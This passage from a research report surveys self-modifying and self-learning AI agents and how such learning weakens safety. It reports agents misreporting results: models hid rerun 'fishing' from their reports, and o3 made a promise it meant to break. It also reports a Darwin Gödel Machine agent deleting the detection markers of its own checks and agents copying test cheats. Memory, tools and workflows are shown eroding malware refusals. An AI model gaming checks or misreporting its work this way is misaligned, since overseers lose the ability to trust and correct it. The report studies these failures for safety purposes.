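| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| RetroAgent, reflection by prompting | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| RetroAgent, reflection also trained | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

In the last row, the model also earns a reward for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were less consistent. Training the reflections improved performance on WebShop (80.5% against 71.9%) but made it much worse on Sokoban (24.5% against 39.1%), perhaps because the two training goals interfered with each other.

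Training the weights clearly beats writing notes for a frozen model here. The reflections contribute less than they appear to in the table, because RetroAgent also discounts rewards, meaning that it gives the steps of an attempt different weights when it adds up their rewards. This change alone raised ordinary reinforcement learning from 66.9% to 74.7% on WebShop, so about half of RetroAgent's 15-point lead there is not due to reflection.

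It is also unclear how much of the lessons ended up in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed the stored lessons at test time, the best version's score fell from 82.3% to 77.1%, and they conclude that most of the benefit was already in the weights. But 77.1% is only 2.4 points above ordinary training with discounting, and repeated runs of the two methods had standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.7 points. The lessons may have helped more as text in the context than by changing the weights.

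Success also depended on how the program chose lessons. The agent's success rate was 74.7% without lessons. It fell to 70.1% when the program picked lessons only by their similarity to the task, and rose to 78.6% when the program also considered how useful each lesson had been and gave rarely used ones a chance.

Any developer who has the weights and an environment that resets can now train a model on an agent's experience. Needing a resettable environment rules out more cases than needing the weights, because an agent doing real work can rarely repeat a task and may never receive feedback on its performance.

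### Training data the model writes for itself

People often learn a chapter better by making notes on it than by rereading it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea in a system called SEAL. The goal was for Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its context. Fine-tuning the model on the passage itself raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

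With SEAL, the model first writes a list of the passage's implications. From a sentence saying that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, it might infer that building began around 1924. Zweiger and colleagues call such a list a self-edit. The inner update then has three steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit.
2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
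3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

To keep the fine-tuning cheap, the program uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, and $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they have 65,536 numbers to train between them instead of the 16.8 million in $W$.

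An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the program runs the inner update on every one. The program keeps the self-edit that helped most with each passage, discards the rest, and fine-tunes the model on those it kept. The cycle then repeats with the new model. Zweiger and colleagues chose this crude form of reinforcement learning because more sophisticated algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization, proved unstable.

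"Self-Adapting Language Models" compares the training data SEAL generates after two rounds of reinforcement learning with other training data. In one test the model learns a single passage at a time, and in the other it learns 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
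| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop added 7.3 points on single passages. It made a small model about as good as GPT-4.1 at writing the small model's training data, since the 0.7-point difference between them means little.

In a second experiment, the model chose the settings for its own training. The tasks came from ARC, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Llama-3.2-1B could ask for extra examples, such as rotated or reflected grids, and could set the step size and the number of passes over the data. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices (29 of 40, on eight puzzles) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The best known settings, which people had found by hand, did better and scored 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues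 had picked puzzles that the model could solve with those settings.

Judging the self-edits is the slow part. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but judging a self-edit requires training a model and testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 250 self-edits therefore takes two to three hours if they run one after another, even with a small model and short passages.

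Someone also has to supply questions and correct answers for every passage in the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions while the passage is still in its context. This would save work, but if the model misread the passage, the same mistake would appear in the training data and in the test.

Changing the weights may not be worth the effort for plain facts. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model understands them well when they are in its context, so an agent could save them as text and search for the right one. Changing the weights makes more sense when there is too much material to search and read, or when the lesson is a habit that the model doesn't reliably pick up from notes.

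### Editing weights without training

In SEAL, the model chooses what to train on, but the training program still computes the new weights. In November 2026, two research groups had language models choose the new weights themselves.

Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. According to InternetUA's *GPT-6 Astra виправила іншу нейромережу* (2026), Astra found the mechanism behind the repetition and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

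On 5 December, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) reported on an open model that analyses its own errors and modifies its own parameters, whereas in the previous example one model edited another. The article's description fits an experiment with Qwen3.5-27B in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026).

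The model worked on a copy of its weights in sessions that ran roughly as follows:

1. It received its graded answers to practice problems, with statistics on how it failed.
2. It wrote Python code to read and change the weights. It could also ask to see hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.
3. It tested an edit by having the original and the edited copy answer the same problems with the same random seeds. It could run itself 20 times in all.
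4. It submitted the edit or withdrew it.

The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model could not simply start a training run.

In one session, the model learned that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It therefore looked for something that distinguished the two kinds of answer. Its first few edits, to late layers, made things worse. It then took the average hidden state at layer 8 for 20 finished answers and for 20 unfinished ones, and found the direction $u$ leading from the first average to the second. Finally, it changed the two matrices through which that layer writes its output:

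$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\, u u^{\top} W$$

If $u$ has length 1, this shrinks the layer's output along $u$ by 5% and leaves every other direction unchanged. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the program tested the edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. In eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and only added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type.

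The gain is real, but it comes from the model finishing its answers. In one case the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens, while the edited model stopped and answered. A control program that interrupts repetition might recover some of the same answers without changing the weights. The experiment by Takehi and colleagues suggests a similar limit. Astra achieved very little when it tried to help another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which made calculation errors instead of getting stuck.

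The edits also did not build on each other, because every session began from the original weights. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose each time a submitted edit replaced the previous one over the eight sessions, but three unrelated edits would come out in ascending order of accuracy one time in six by chance.

In a separate test, the researchers used strong noise to overwrite eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model had to find the fault, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It correctly identified the damaged matrix from its largest weight, which was 1,397 times the median, compared with at most 162 times in the other matrices it checked. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix, but also capped values in 19 undamaged ones. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the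 undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

Smaller models in the same family couldn't do any of this. The 2B model made no edits. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, and their edited versions solved none of the test problems. The 4B model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9B model submitted one that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero. Each of these models had only one session per task, so the size at which the ability appears is uncertain.

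In the laboratory, a model can therefore write an update to its own weights that helps it on new problems. Each of these successes is a single update from a known starting point. An agent that learned this way in daily use would need hundreds of updates in a row, and so far the results after many updates are worse than after one.

### Forgetting after weight updates

Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a stream of passages. The model updated itself on each one, then answered questions about all the passages it had learned so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but it didn't collapse. The method included no protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline for a small model, and a fairly old one.

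The arithmetic of training shows why this happens. For a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on new material, the loss on old material changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old loss falls too. For example, learning one date format may help with another. If the gradients conflict, the step that teaches the new material makes the model worse at the old material. The fine-tuning program measures loss only on the new examples, so it doesn't detect this.

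Forgetting can also affect the ability to learn. In RetroAgent, the version that reflected by prompting became steadily worse at judging its attempts as it got better at the tasks. Training on the tasks had changed the weights its reflections depended on. When Zhang and colleagues trained reflection alongside the tasks, the accuracy of reflection dipped and then recovered. An agent that trains only on its tasks could slowly lose the self-assessment that its later training relies on.

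There are several partial remedies besides mixing in old training data. A developer can keep each lesson in its own add-on weights and load it only when needed. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that lower performance on earlier tasks, or restricting updates to directions that leave earlier knowledge undisturbed. All of these protect the abilities that somebody thought to include. Fan and colleagues' 490 test problems, for instance, came from the same collection as the practice problems, so the rise in accuracy can't show whether the edit cost the model anything in, say, translation. (The same kind of damage can reach a model's safety training, as a later section explains.)

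### An agent that redesigns a network during training

The work described so far leaves the architecture unchanged. In an experiment, the company doubleAI put an agent inside a training run and let it change the network while the network was still learning. The only account is the company's own, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), which describes the results as early.

The agent reads the network's internal state to find what the network is failing to learn. It can then change the training data, the objective, the rule for updating the weights, or the architecture. To change the architecture, it writes short programs, compares them, and turns the best one into a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. Ordinary training then continues and determines how much the network relies on that layer. The agent also builds its own measuring tools, including the "phantom gradient",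 which estimates where the network would benefit from something it doesn't yet have.

The clearest result comes from CLRS-Text, a benchmark on which models carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting, in text. A normally trained network handled the input sizes it had trained on but failed at the sizes in between, even after training for twice as long. With code layers, its accuracy at those in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%.

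CLRS-Text is a favourable test for this method. A sorting program works on a list of any length, so an agent that can write one has a large advantage over gradient descent on this kind of task. doubleAI makes the related point that code can express rules but not the countless statistical patterns in a large body of data. The result is better evidence that an agent can spot and install a missing algorithm than that it can design a better general-purpose language model.

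In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the network being modified. It added a code layer that reads its own hidden states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have only about 60 problems between them, so the gain is roughly four problems. An independent group would need to repeat the experiment with more problems before anyone relied on the result. The experiment also did not show a self-improvement loop, since nobody has reported that the improved model then designed a better code layer than the original could.

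### Whether models can invent training methods

A code layer patches an existing network. To design a successor, a model would have to devise a method, implement it, and test whether it works, as AI researchers do. Evidence from the second half of 2026 on whether models can do this is mixed, and the results depend heavily on which of these steps the model has to do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the whole job of inventing a technique for the later stages of training. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

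On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for time and excluding anything outside the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this effect. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out of its report. This is a serious fault in a system that modifies itself, because it would lead the system to adopt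 changes that do nothing.

Newer models did better, but the comparison is unfair because the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also made a second attempt with access to the original paper. None of them matched the paper's result, so implementing an idea seems to be difficult, as well as coming up with one.

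Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to assess the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this kind of failure because they use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the study dates from July.

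Models do better on narrower work. Owen and Bye cite evidence that AI can handle software engineering for AI research, create datasets, and keep improving a result with a defined measure of success.

These findings are compatible, because current models can make progress when someone else sets the question and a clear measure tracks their success. They have done worse when they also had to find an original idea and report honestly on whether it worked. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have, so these results may soon be out of date.

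What happens inside an AI company is harder to measure, but it may matter more than any of these tests. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed progress at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Based on this, they now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers entirely, unless companies deliberately slow down.

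The estimate is very uncertain, and METR itself calls the share due to AI a guess. If it's roughly right, models already contribute a good deal to the design of their successors, while people choose the goals, allocate the computers and decide what to release. So self-designed training is feasible today as a joint effort, but none of this evidence shows a model designing a better successor alone, from the idea to the finished training run.

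### Access, cost and slow tests

An agent can only change weights it can access. If it calls a commercial model over the internet, the weights are on the provider's computers, and the agent can neither read the hidden states nor change the weights. That is why SEAL, RetroAgent and the self-editing experiments all used open models. The strongest closed models can be modified this way only inside the company that owns them or with its help, which is a strong practical barrier for most agents.

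The computing resources needed vary widely with the kind of change. Running a 27-billion-weight model takes about two bytes of memory per weight, or 54 gigabytes. Training all of its weights with a standard optimiser takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 432 gigabytes, because the program also has to store gradients and running averages. Training only small add-on weights avoids most of this extra memory. Direct editing avoids all of it, and each of the sessions that produced the largest gains Fan and colleagues report took a few hours on one GPU.

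Testing is often the slower part. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 57% to 58%. With 200 problems and one answer to each, the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points, so the test couldn't distinguish the improvement from noise. Fan and colleagues used 490 problems with eight answers each, which can take 64 million tokens for one version of the model at up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Giving both versions the same problems and seeds makes the comparison more precise, but confirming a small gain still takes a lot of computing, and an agent that skips this step will eventually keep an edit that made it worse.

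Each test of a new training method or architecture requires a training run. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, a contest in training a small language model more efficiently. Some attempts lasted up to eight days on eight GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours. A method that works best in a small model can still fail in one a thousand times larger, and the only sure way to find out is to train the larger model.

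## How learning can weaken an agent's safety

An agent that modifies itself usually keeps a change that raises its score on some task. The same change can make the agent more willing to write malware, leak private data or cheat, which a programming benchmark won't detect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended harmful change misevolution. They looked for it in agents that had learned from their own work, and most of their tests involved no attacker.

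They examined four paths, which between them cover all three kinds of learning. Self-training changes the weights and workflow optimisation changes the control program, so both are structural. Memory is verbal learning, and making tools is procedural. (Downloading tools fits less well, because the agent doesn't make them from experience.)

| Path | Kind of learning | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
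|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Structural (weights) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Verbal | Refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Making tools | Procedural | Unsafe handling of a later task | – | 65.5% | – |
| Downloading tools | Procedural | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Structural (control program) | Refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

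The figure for making tools is an average over eight models. Each of the other rows gives a result for a single model, and the models differ, so the table can't show which path is most dangerous.

### Self-training

Absolute-Zero trains a model without outside data. The model invents coding problems and solves them, a Python interpreter checks the answers, and reinforcement learning updates the model using the results. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help. The share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The effect was much larger for requests for malicious code. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder refused 50 of 160 such requests before training and one afterwards.

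None of these models was very safe to begin with. But the problems and solutions they had trained on contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models weren't imitating bad examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the original coding model on only the correct solutions, its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.3%. Reinforcement learning had lowered it only to 63.5%. This looks like the forgetting described in the previous section, since the training program measures success on code and doesn't reward refusals.

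SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it made the edit. Over 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Training also raised its success at tasks in one code editor from 13.0% to 40.5%, so some of the increase in unsafe completions may come from a greater ability to finish tasks, including harmful ones, but that doesn't explain why it stopped refusing to edit the video.

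The remedy was a short round of extra training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. It recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points one model had lost on HarmBench. That model had the smallest loss of the four, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work for the coding model that had almost stopped refusing. Someone also has to supply the examples and run the training, which makes the agent less autonomous.

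### Memory

SE-Agent, a coding agent, distils strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues had it work through 50 SWE-bench problems three times using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. They then put the strategies in the model's context and asked it for malware. The model's refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies but fell to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed.

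The drop in refusals may be due to framing rather than the strategies themselves, because the new context also told the model that it could learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks", which presents the request for malware as another engineering task. A test with the same framing and an equal amount of unrelated text in place of the strategies would help separate the two explanations. Adding a sentence that told the model the memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the drop, with no loss on SWE-bench.

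Another experiment gave agents a misleading history of what had worked. Its 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and each included three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one case, a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?" and the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned the best ratings. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance and explained that the poor ratings for such advice probably came from cases that weren't emergencies.

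In one run, unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model gave an unsafe response without memory. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent repeats whatever scored well and ignores what the user or the company needs. A warning like the one for SE-Agent lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

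The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a skewed memory, not how often memories become skewed. They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. It behaved well for 60 rounds, then abruptly got worse after receiving a high rating for a refund it should have refused. This feedback may not have been entirely natural either. Under the published instructions, one simulated customer gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about the product.

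### Tools

Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks to test tools that agents make for themselves. The first task in a pair is harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The agent writes and saves a tool for it. The second task is similar but risky. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose name directs it outside the folder, and if the unpacking tool doesn't check for this, the file could overwrite the system's list of users.

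Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, averaged over eight models. In about half of these failures the tool had a flaw, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation required. In another example, an agent made a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could still identify patients.

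The study had no comparison agent that faced the second task without a saved tool. Such an agent might write equally careless code from scratch. The results therefore show that a skill library can preserve a flaw and carry it into a more sensitive setting, but not that libraries make agents less safe overall. The researchers propose scanning each tool before saving it and having a second model check it before reuse, but they didn't test this.

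Their experiment with downloaded tools does involve an attacker. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked models to turn each one into a tool. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples. This low rate partly reflects the instructions, which told the models to read mainly the project's description and treat the code as a reference. When the instructions also asked them to assess the project's safety, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5%, but each still let almost a third of the malicious projects through.

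### Workflows

AFlow searches for a better control program by trying different sequences of model calls. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on short programming exercises with Qwen2.5-72B. The program started as a single call and ended as three independent attempts followed by a step that chooses among them. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

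No line of the new workflow looks dangerous. The trouble comes from the last step, which favours the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains very little detail. Suppose each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, and the last step picks a refusal only when it has no alternative. The whole workflow then refuses in

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of cases, close to the measured 5.6%. In reality, three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a sensible way to get better code can remove most of a model's refusals without changing the model.

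A one-sentence instruction in the last step to avoid unsafe solutions raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%. This kind of fix also requires someone to notice which step caused the problem, and nobody knows in advance what steps a search will produce.

### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). They work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as several of the original researchers did, and Shao is a co-author, so the replication isn't independent.

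The misleading histories still worked on ten of the 11 models. Across all 11, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 12.5% without memory to 66.4% with it, and a warning lowered it to 53.2%. In customer service, all ten of those models gave unsafe responses in at least nine of ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the 40 cases. An agent with memory can therefore avoid the problem, though the report doesn't explain why this model did.

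Warnings had uneven effects. With a warning, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses fell from ten out of ten to none in sales but stayed at ten in customer service. Kimi K2's unsafe responses in sales rose from eight to ten.

In the tool tests, agents reused a saved tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before learning, but the agents had no saved tools to reuse then, so this doesn't provide the comparison missing from the first study. The agents also accepted 82% to 95% of malicious downloaded projects. A warning cut this to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left it at 87% for Kimi K2. The first two models can evidently find the malicious code but don't look for it unless told to.

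Verbal learning can also make an agent more careful if it reads about safety. In one experiment, agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents. Some of them rewrote the file of standing instructions that shapes their behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden instructions telling them to reveal secrets or take unauthorised actions. All four fell for fewer of the attacks, with improvements of one, one, three and six pages. The differences are small, and three of the models were using a file written by another model. The likely reason for the improvement is that 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts discussed safety.

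### What the rates mean for agents in use

These experiments measure how an agent behaves once it is in a dangerous situation, not how often an agent in use gets into one. If one request in 10,000 asks a coding agent for malware, a fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% means 45 more unrefused malware requests per million requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on the malware. The refund cases involve a more common situation, because any shop's customers routinely ask about exchanges.

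A company's own controls might also stop much of the harm. For example, a payment system could reject a refund that nobody had requested. But the longest simulated service history was 100 rounds, and an agent in use might learn for months. Since safety declined gradually in self-training but suddenly in the refund experiment, it is hard to predict an agent's later safety from a good first week or a slow trend. Measuring the real risk would require testing agents regularly as they learn from actual customers.

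### When the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the detection markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test logs, mentioned earlier, began when the agent failed to run its unit tests and instead wrote text that looked like the output of a successful run. That text became part of its context, and in later steps the agent wrongly treated it as proof that its code had passed.

The researchers tested whether the system could fix the problem. They added markers that showed when the agent had really used a tool, wrote a function that used the markers to detect false claims, and asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve its score on that function. According to Sakana AI, many of the resulting edits did address the false claims. In some cases, however, the agent removed the markers despite instructions not to. The function could then no longer detect false claims, and one such agent got a perfect score.

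This doesn't require any wish to deceive. Let $h$ be the number of false claims an agent makes and $q$ the share of them that the detector catches. The search sees only the product,

$$\text{measured false claims} = q \times h$$

and it can lower the product by reducing either factor. Suppose an agent makes ten false claims and the detector catches nine. An edit that makes the agent more careful might leave two false claims and a measured count of 1.8. An edit that deletes the markers leaves all ten and a measured count of zero. The search ranks the second edit higher, and it is probably easier to write as well.

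The instruction not to touch the markers makes such an edit less likely, but it doesn't affect the score if the edit appears anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a search generates 80 proposals and each has a 2% chance of breaking the rule. The chance that at least one breaks it is $1 - 0.98^{80}$, or about 80%, and selection then tends to keep that proposal. A search that tries many edits and keeps the highest scorers is therefore likely to find gaps in its own measurements. Putting the scoring function out of the agent's reach doesn't prevent this if the agent still produces the evidence that the function uses.

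The researchers caught the tampering because the system keeps a record of every change. Sakana AI reports that its reviews found modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", and argues that the same loop could make agents safer. The changes that fixed false claims without tampering give this argument some support. A search can improve safety, like anything else, if there is a good way to measure it.

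The reviews are less reassuring than they seem. AFlow's edits were also only about coding, and reading them wouldn't have revealed that the agent had nearly stopped refusing to write malware. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents use a similar design, in which a model chooses among several attempts. Finding out whether this made them less safe would require a safety test, not just a review of the code.

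### Cheats that agents learn from each other

An agent can also learn a bad habit from the stored work of other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

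GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The shared file stores text, so this is verbal learning from other agents' experience rather than the agent's own.

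The label explains part of the effect. With no example to copy, 44% of lone agents cheated after reading a single sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests will be accepted. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the rate to 96%. The increase was larger for GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

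Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. When a separate copy of the same model reviewed the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was labelled as accepted.

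Most of the effect of seeing a cheat accepted disappeared when the conversation ended. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. By the stricter definition of learning used in this report, these agents had learned little and had mostly reacted to the conversation they were in. The danger is greater if the cheat itself stays in a file that every new agent reads, or if a developer later uses accepted work as training data.

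In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and breaking the rule was the only way to get work accepted. Real projects usually give an agent an honest way to succeed, so the rates would probably be lower there.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning can build a related tendency into the weights, because it trains a model towards whatever the grader rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that aims to do the task well and one that aims for a high grade usually behave alike and score the same. When the grader makes mistakes, the model that aims for a high grade scores higher. Across many different tasks, working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that nearly always works.

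To tell the two kinds of model apart, one has to change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The test had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In these, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
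2. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that they could finish only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
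| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make a promise it intended to break.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions were simply absorbing the documents better. They gave different authorities conflicting but harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Sensitivity to the grader grew during training, while choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others.

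When the researchers tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly suggested a slight preference for the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's training, which had worked less well than the other models'. The results show what training for capability alone can produce, but they don't describe the o3 that the public used, because the versions tested had no safety training.

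People ran this training, so it was structural learning but not self-modification. An agent that retrains itself on scores would be under the same pressure, with fewer people watching. Its safety would also be harder to test. A model that follows its grader may refuse every harmful request in a safety test because it expects a reward for refusing. Before-and-after comparisons like those Shao and colleagues made could then show no decline, even if the agent had become less safe when it believed nobody was grading it.

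## Checks on self-modification: proof, testing, reversal and human review

A change can make an agent better at its tasks but less safe, so someone or something has to decide which changes to keep. The strongest check would be a proof that a change is an improvement. Tests give weaker assurance, and undoing a change helps only after it has caused trouble. People can also confine an agent and read its edits, but they can read only as many edits as they have time for.

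### What the Gödel Machine has to prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that spends part of its time on its task and the rest searching for proofs about itself. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but first it has to prove that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current program})$$

Here $u$ is utility, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

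$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of continuing to search, because a machine that keeps its current program may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore passes only if it beats waiting. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the expected reward depends on any changes the new program makes to itself. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

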